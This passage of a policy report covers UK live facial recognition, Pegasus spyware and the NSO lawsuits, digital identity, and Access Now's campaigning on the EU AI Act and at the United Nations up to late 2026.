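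The ruling therefore settles only whether the policy passes the legality test, the first of the three tests for restricting a right. The open letter is mostly an argument about necessity and proportionality. Page (2026) likewise points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered.

The litigation does provide some evidence for regulation. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. The London policy has criteria for both. Courts can evidently make the police more disciplined in using the cameras, even if the police still write the criteria.

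### Where bans and deployments stood in 2026

American cities adopted some of the earliest bans. San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, extended a ban to private businesses in 2020. The EU's AI Act restricts live biometric identification by police but allows exceptions.

Britain is expanding its use of facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In November it was also testing handheld facial recognition with 100 officers, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The government has paid to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales.

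Private surveillance is growing alongside it. Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) describes software that lets Facewatch send photographs of members of the public to police without the knowledge of the people pictured. The 2021 letter had warned about private watchlists and about companies passing surveillance data to the authorities.

Ministers intend to regulate this growth. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a new independent regulator and a statute covering police and other public bodies. If a force broke the rules, the regulator could seek a court order stopping it from using the technology. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

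William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, agrees with the campaigners about the danger but not the remedy. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he writes that these technologies "conflict directly with fundamental human rights", but that clear legislation and effective safeguards can mitigate the risks. He asks how the government will define necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a use is acceptable, and whether the regulator will have enough money. He expects facial recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones.

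British experience counts against the claim that nobody can make the technology accurate or regulate it. It better supports the campaigners' prediction that uses will multiply once the equipment exists. If every high street had cameras, a future government could track its opponents by changing the watchlist and the law. A ban would make that harder, but it would also prevent arrests like those in Croydon.

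### What spyware lets its customer see

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known commercial spyware. Its "zero-click" form infects a phone without the owner opening a link. The customer can then access everything on the device and the data connected to it, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Zero-click spyware*. Encryption does not protect messages from the spyware, which reads them on the phone after they have been decrypted. Axios' *Human rights activists seek moratorium on spyware* (2022) explains that such software can also switch on the camera and microphone without the owner knowing.

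A phone infected with spyware may show no sign of it, so victims need technical help. Access Now's helpline staff work with forensic researchers who copy data from a phone and search it for traces of known spyware. In January 2022 Access Now and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. Many worked for the news outlet El Faro. Such findings protect the people whose phones are examined and give campaigners and lawyers evidence that neither the spyware's seller nor its customer would volunteer.

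The harm can go beyond lost privacy. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Governments and tech investors under pressure to act*, researcher Meredith Veit cites links between Pegasus spyware and at least 300 acts of physical violence in more than 45 countries. These links do not prove that the spyware caused the violence, but a phone's location and messages would help an attacker.

Governments have a better argument for spyware than for scanning crowds. They can direct it at one suspect, and a judge can approve its use in advance. Solomon opposes weakening encryption for everyone, and spyware lets police read a suspect's encrypted messages without doing that. But a customer abroad can ignore any conditions on its use, and the target may never find out. CPJ's article argues that a tool giving unlimited access to a whole device fails the tests of necessity and proportionality, whoever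 uses it.

Solomon would outlaw the sale, distribution and use of commercial spyware, but that ban alone would not stop a state from building its own. It would most affect governments that can afford to buy spyware but lack the expertise to make it. CPJ's article calls for a ban on both public and private suppliers, which would also cover spyware built by states, but states would have to give up much more to agree to it.

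### From a moratorium to a ban

On 25 May 2022 Solomon took the campaign to Davos during the World Economic Forum, speaking at a press conference with the heads of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch and an official from the UN human rights office, among others. They called for a moratorium, a temporary halt, on the trade in spyware. The coalition also wanted governments to regulate spyware developers and prosecute those that broke the law, according to the CyberPeace Institute, which took part.

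Access Now used Davos to appeal to investors. Its *Human rights leaders at Davos* (2022) put reassessing investment in the trade on the agenda. *As the WEF meets, pressure is on the world's powerbrokers* (2022), an unsigned Access Now article, argued that there was "no business case for spyware technology". It cited lawsuits, American trade restrictions and the collapse of the German vendor FinFisher, and urged companies to remove spyware firms from their platforms, client lists and investment portfolios.

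In the memo two years later, Solomon wrote more bluntly that private-equity investors are often behind spyware companies, and told campaigners to "bring their names to light". Exposure could influence a pension fund that worries about its reputation, but it will do less to a private owner with no reputation to protect. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes spyware investors as "even more opaque" and says their answers to civil society rarely address the main human rights risks.

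By then Solomon was asking for a ban. A moratorium could end with governments finding acceptable rules and resuming the trade, an outcome his memo excludes. The earlier demand for a moratorium may have been easier for a broad coalition to support, particularly one that included a UN office. It also contrasted with the 2021 letter on biometrics, which had already called for more than a pause.

### The WhatsApp case and the industry in 2026

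The main legal test began in October 2019, when WhatsApp sued NSO in California. WhatsApp accused NSO of trying to infect about 1,400 devices through the WhatsApp messaging service and said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019).

WhatsApp won its lawsuit against NSO, and in 2025 a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the sum excessive and cut it to about $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. Compensatory damages brought the total to $4.4 million, or around $3,100 per targeted device. Hamilton also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which could cost the company more than the damages because it sells access to phones.

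Enforcing the court order proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of tricking users into clicking malicious links and testing its products on WhatsApp accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta files suit against Israel's NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp*. Meta's investigator had found 23 new accounts with features the company associated with NSO. But WhatsApp would not explain its detection methods in detail, and in October Hamilton ruled that it had not provided the "clear and convincing evidence" needed to hold NSO in contempt. In *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Access Now lawyer Natalia Krapiva said that requiring such disclosures would teach spyware makers how to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for much the same reason.

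The El Faro journalists have fared worse. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that attackers used Pegasus against them at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. The journalists asked a court to make NSO delete their data and name its client. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* says their lawyers will appeal.

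In 2022 Access Now suggested that the setbacks might be "just the start of the industry's end", and noted reports that NSO was close to financial collapse. Instead, NSO found new funding, and in October 2025 it confirmed that an American investment group had taken control. The lawsuits have made hacking WhatsApp riskier and more expensive, but a large technology company needed six years to win an order that it then could not enforce. Individual victims have even less chance of stopping a vendor by suing, which strengthens Solomon's case for dealing with the trade through legislation.

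### Digital identity

Solomon applies similar reasoning to digital identity systems, which people use to prove who they are to a government office or a bank. He warns against systems that collect as much data as possible and centralise information about people's choices and behaviour, because they can give states and companies more control over people. He thinks much of what governments and vendors now promote as "digital public infrastructure" has the same flaws.

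The two kinds of matching are harder to keep separate when the government stores everyone's biometrics centrally. An office that checks a pensioner's fingerprint or face is performing one-to-one verification, but police could search the same database to identify people in a crowd. Even if the pensioner freely agreed to the office's check, she did not agree to the police search.

Tunisia is Solomon's example of how quickly political conditions can change. Campaigners made great progress there after the 2011 revolution, but by 2024 the government was pushing ahead with biometric identity cards while targeting activists and restricting speech online. A biometric database can outlast the government that builds it, so a promise from today's ministers not to misuse it offers limited protection.

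He does not call for a ban on digital identity, and his argument does not require one, because the danger he describes comes largely from central storage and excessive collection, which designers can avoid. For example, a card that holds the only copy of its owner's fingerprint can confirm her identity without a central database.

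## What did Access Now win and lose in the EU AI Act and at the United Nations?

Access Now and its allies helped get bans, impact assessments and a public register into the EU's AI Act. They did not get most of what they wanted on police, border and security agencies. At the United Nations, governments have accepted much of the same human rights language, but mostly in non-binding texts.

### Rights or risks

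Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of technology, while rights-based regulation requires whoever uses the technology to show that it respects the rights everyone holds. Early in 2021, while the European Commission was drafting the AI Act, Fanny Hidvégi, Daniel Leufer and Estelle Massé argued for the rights-based approach in Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*.

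They argue that risk assessment works when a company is judging dangers to its own operations, but the Commission's plan would have companies judge dangers to other people's rights, with a financial reason to play them down. A system wrongly rated low-risk would escape oversight. Their example is software that guesses gender from faces, which many people consider trivial but which systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people.

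Their model was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people rights over their data however small the risk, and requires risk assessments only in particular situations, such as a data breach. For AI, they wanted a human rights impact assessment for every application. The level of risk could then help decide what should follow. They wanted a ban on any use that no safeguard could make acceptable.

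Risk tiers can also protect rights, because they let regulators with limited staff spend their time on software that screens asylum seekers rather than on spam filters. The authors also go too far when they write that rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". Judges weigh competing interests whenever they test proportionality, and the EU's Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. Their stronger argument is that a company should not do the weighing in its own case.

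Access Now itself soon accepted a mixture. In August 2021, it called the Commission's draft "a workable framework" and proposed six grounds for banning a use of AI, four of them worded in terms of risk (Access Now, 2021). One covers a risk "so severe that even a low probability is intolerable", and the same reasoning is central to the case for frontier safety.

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that the EU regulates technology mainly to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable, and uses rights as instruments for that purpose. They reject the common academic view that rights drive European technology law. They would agree with Access Now that the AI Act is risk-based, but they say the same of the GDPR. Even if they are right about the motive, people can still use the GDPR to get their files. A law seems better judged by what it lets affected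 people demand than by why legislators passed it, and by that test the AI Act offers much less than the GDPR.

### The demands and the final law

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. It bans some uses and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and much police work. Access Now proposed changes to the draft in its August submission, and later that year it made similar demands in a joint statement with more than 110 other organisations.

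| Issue | What Access Now and its allies wanted | What the 2024 Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Full bans on biometric identification in public spaces, emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring, and a way to add more | Extends the social scoring ban to companies but bans the other uses only in part. The Commission reviews the list yearly, but adding a ban takes new legislation |
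| High-risk classification | Power to add whole new areas to the list | Lets the Commission add uses only within existing areas, and lets providers exempt some systems themselves |
| Impact assessments | One from every deployer of a high-risk system | Requires them from public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Public register | Every high-risk use, public or private | Covers public bodies' uses but not most private ones. Police and migration entries are secret |
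| Remedies | Individual rights, reasoned decisions and a complaints procedure | Allows complaints to a regulator and gives a right to an explanation of some decisions |
| Migration | Bans on a range of uses at borders | Permits emotion recognition there, and gives large EU migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply |
| National security | Exemptions only case by case | Exempts any system used solely for national security |

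The bans may be the campaign's largest success. The Commission had proposed none in its 2020 white paper. Access Now and 61 other groups called for them, 116 members of the European Parliament backed the idea, and the 2021 draft of the Act included four bans.

The duties on deployers followed a similar course. The draft imposed few, and the final Act requires impact assessments and registration from many deployers. A coalition scorecard, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), claims credit for persuading lawmakers to include both requirements. Leufer and his colleague Caterina Rodelli contributed to it. The sequence of events supports the claim, but the EU's data protection authorities had criticised the same gap in a joint opinion that Access Now's submission cites throughout. Access Now's share of the credit is therefore hard to isolate.

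The assessments are also weaker than the campaigners wanted. A deployer must list the risks to people and say what it will do if they occur. Amnesty International points out that the deployer has no explicit duty to decide whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. A welfare office could record wrongful refusals as a known risk and still switch the system on.

Article 6(3) was a worse defeat. It lets the provider of a system on the high-risk list decide that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document and register that decision, and cannot exempt a system that profiles people. But a company that benefits from a low rating still makes the first judgment, much as Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé had feared.

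### A suspect at the station

Article 5 of the AI Act bans real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Police use this technology when, for example, they compare the faces of people passing cameras at a railway station with a suspect's photograph. The ban has an exception for finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. This exception covers murder but not pickpocketing. Other exceptions cover missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction, and threats to life or of terrorism.

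The police would still need a national law that allows such searches, an impact assessment, an entry in the register, and permission from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start the search first and apply for permission within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. They may not make a decision that harms the man legally based on the match alone.

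If he has already left and the police search last week's recordings, the Act classes the search as high-risk but does not ban it. The police must seek authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The search must be connected to a crime, but not necessarily a serious one, so they could look for the pickpocket too.

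Access Now argued in 2021 that the distinction between live and recorded searches is "all but meaningless" for fundamental rights. The argument is a good one for protests, since people may be just as likely to stay at home if they expect the police to identify them a week later as if they fear a live camera. The distinction matters more for the man at the station, because officers can use a live match to stop him on the spot.

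The rules also depend on who is carrying out the surveillance. The ban on live scanning does not cover the railway company's own guards, although data protection law restricts them. The Act does not apply at all to an intelligence service acting solely for national security.

The exception for suspects is still narrower than in the Commission's draft, which covered more crimes and only required them to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. It is also stricter than the London police's policy, because police in an EU country need outside permission and a specific target.

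### Access Now's verdict and the case for the Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act that Access Now called "a victory for fundamental rights", despite its gaps on migration. The last negotiations with national governments, that December, removed much of what had pleased the campaigners. Parliament passed the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU* (2024).

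Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) called the law "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation". Leufer said that EU officials had "set the lowest bar possible". Solomon was still executive director, but Leufer and Rodelli spoke for the organisation. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which Access Now co-leads, objected in *A dangerous precedent* (2024) to the separate legal framework for police, migration and national security authorities.

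Leufer's phrase is an exaggeration. A voluntary code would have been a lower bar, and a company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Product safety law also acts earlier than a lawsuit, since the provider of a hiring system must test it before any applicant encounters it. The Act leaves data protection and discrimination law in place, so people keep the claims they already had. A minister could defend the exceptions by arguing that police should be able to search a station for a kidnapped child they believe is there.

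These arguments apply better to employers and banks than to police and border guards. An asylum seeker has more to lose from a faulty system than most consumers do, but the public register will not show her that the authorities use it, so she is unlikely to challenge it.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has delayed and changed parts of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now:

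- **2 February 2025.** The original bans, including the limits on live facial recognition, began to apply.
- **2 August 2026.** Enforcement began, along with duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.
- **2 December 2026.** A ban took effect on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.
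- **2 December 2027.** High-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring and policing software, 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028.** The same duties will reach AI built into regulated products, a year late.

The limits on live scanning already apply at the station, but the Act's rules for searching recordings do not yet. Other data protection law still covers those searches. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations including Access Now.

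Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the delay gives time for technical standards and support measures. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, said it provided legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. Companies have a fair complaint if they must meet requirements whose details nobody has settled. But Access Now had warned in 2021 against leaving so much to private standards bodies, where civil society has little influence, and five years later unfinished standards helped to justify postponing the safeguards.

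Access Now and its partners urged Parliament to reject the Omnibus. They would have preferred timely guidance and better-funded regulators. In their joint position, they warn that providers now have a reason to rush products to market, because a system on the market by December 2027 may escape the full duties unless its maker substantially modifies it.

They did stop the Commission from abolishing the registration duty for providers that exempt themselves under Article 6(3). EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, published in February 2026, carried an appeal against the proposal by 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals. The European Center for Not-for-profit Law's *AI Omnibus* (2026) credits civil society with defeating it. The register survived in a reduced form. A researcher will be able to find out that a company has exempted its hiring software, but the public entry need not include the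 reason or the countries where the software is available.

The nudification ban put the campaigners in an awkward position. Access Now had pointed out in 2021 that labelling a pornographic deepfake does not undo the damage to the woman in it, and had asked for an easier way to add bans. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the ban covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person made without their explicit consent. In the joint position, Access Now and its partners accept that the harm is severe, but object that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's annual review. They also fear that it could cover consensual adult material, or general-purpose models that others have misused.

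The law partly addresses that last fear by allowing providers to sell systems that have adequate safeguards. The procedural complaint is reasonable, but a slower process would probably have delayed protection for the victims.

ECNL sees a greater danger in the companion proposal on data protection, which would narrow the definition of personal data. The proposal was still under negotiation when ECNL wrote in May. A company that could argue its data was not personal could also argue that it was not profiling anyone, and so avoid duties under both the AI Act and the GDPR.

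### Solomon's advice to the United Nations

In his memo, Solomon advised the UN to focus on implementation and to limit new initiatives that "absorb people's time, operate behind closed doors, and often go unheeded". The UN human rights office and independent experts such as David Kaye and Tendayi Achiume had already reported on spyware, encryption, internet shutdowns and AI. Solomon wanted the UN to build on those reports instead of duplicating and weakening them.

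Governments had already accepted the principle behind the AI bans Access Now wanted. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It adopted the resolution without a vote, which was easier because the text is not binding and does not identify those systems. EU member governments fought for exceptions when the EU named particular uses to ban and attached fines.

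World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology, in September 2024. Two months earlier, Solomon had asked the UN to be more open about what would follow the compact and to give people working at the grassroots a central role. In the compact, governments promise to refrain from internet shutdowns and to keep their surveillance and encryption laws in line with international law. The compact does not ban spyware or biometric surveillance.

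The promise on shutdowns is close to what Access Now's #KeepItOn coalition demands. But the UN Human Rights Council had already condemned deliberate disruptions of internet access in 2016, with support from many governments. The coalition's records of shutdowns helped to keep attention on the issue, but they are not evidence that Access Now secured the wording.

The compact also led to two new bodies, against Solomon's advice. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is to summarise research each year without prescribing policy. It also created a global dialogue on AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI, so they exclude the autonomous weapons and targeting systems that concern Solomon.

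His advice applies better to the dialogue than to the panel. Governments already have plenty of places to discuss AI, and Access Now's statement to a UN meeting in July 2026 was, in Solomon's terms, an output rather than an outcome. The panel could add the expertise to assess what advanced models can do, which the human rights office lacks. If its scientists agreed that a particular danger was real, a government would find it harder to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

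The 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society was mainly about who takes part in internet governance. The original summit, held in 2003 and 2005, led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where companies and campaigners sit alongside governments. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent, though it cannot make binding decisions. The decision to make it permanent suits Solomon, who opposes leaving the internet to "closed government-only bodies", but many governments and technical organisations wanted it too.

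Solomon also appealed to the UN Security Council, which can make binding rules. He asked it to consistently consider cybersecurity in protecting civilians, to receive regular reports from the human rights office on digital technology, and to hear briefings from digital rights groups. These requests cover AI only as part of digital technology generally. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, but occasional meetings are not the regular reporting he proposed. China and Russia, whose approach to internet governance he criticises, could veto any resolution that made his concerns binding rules.
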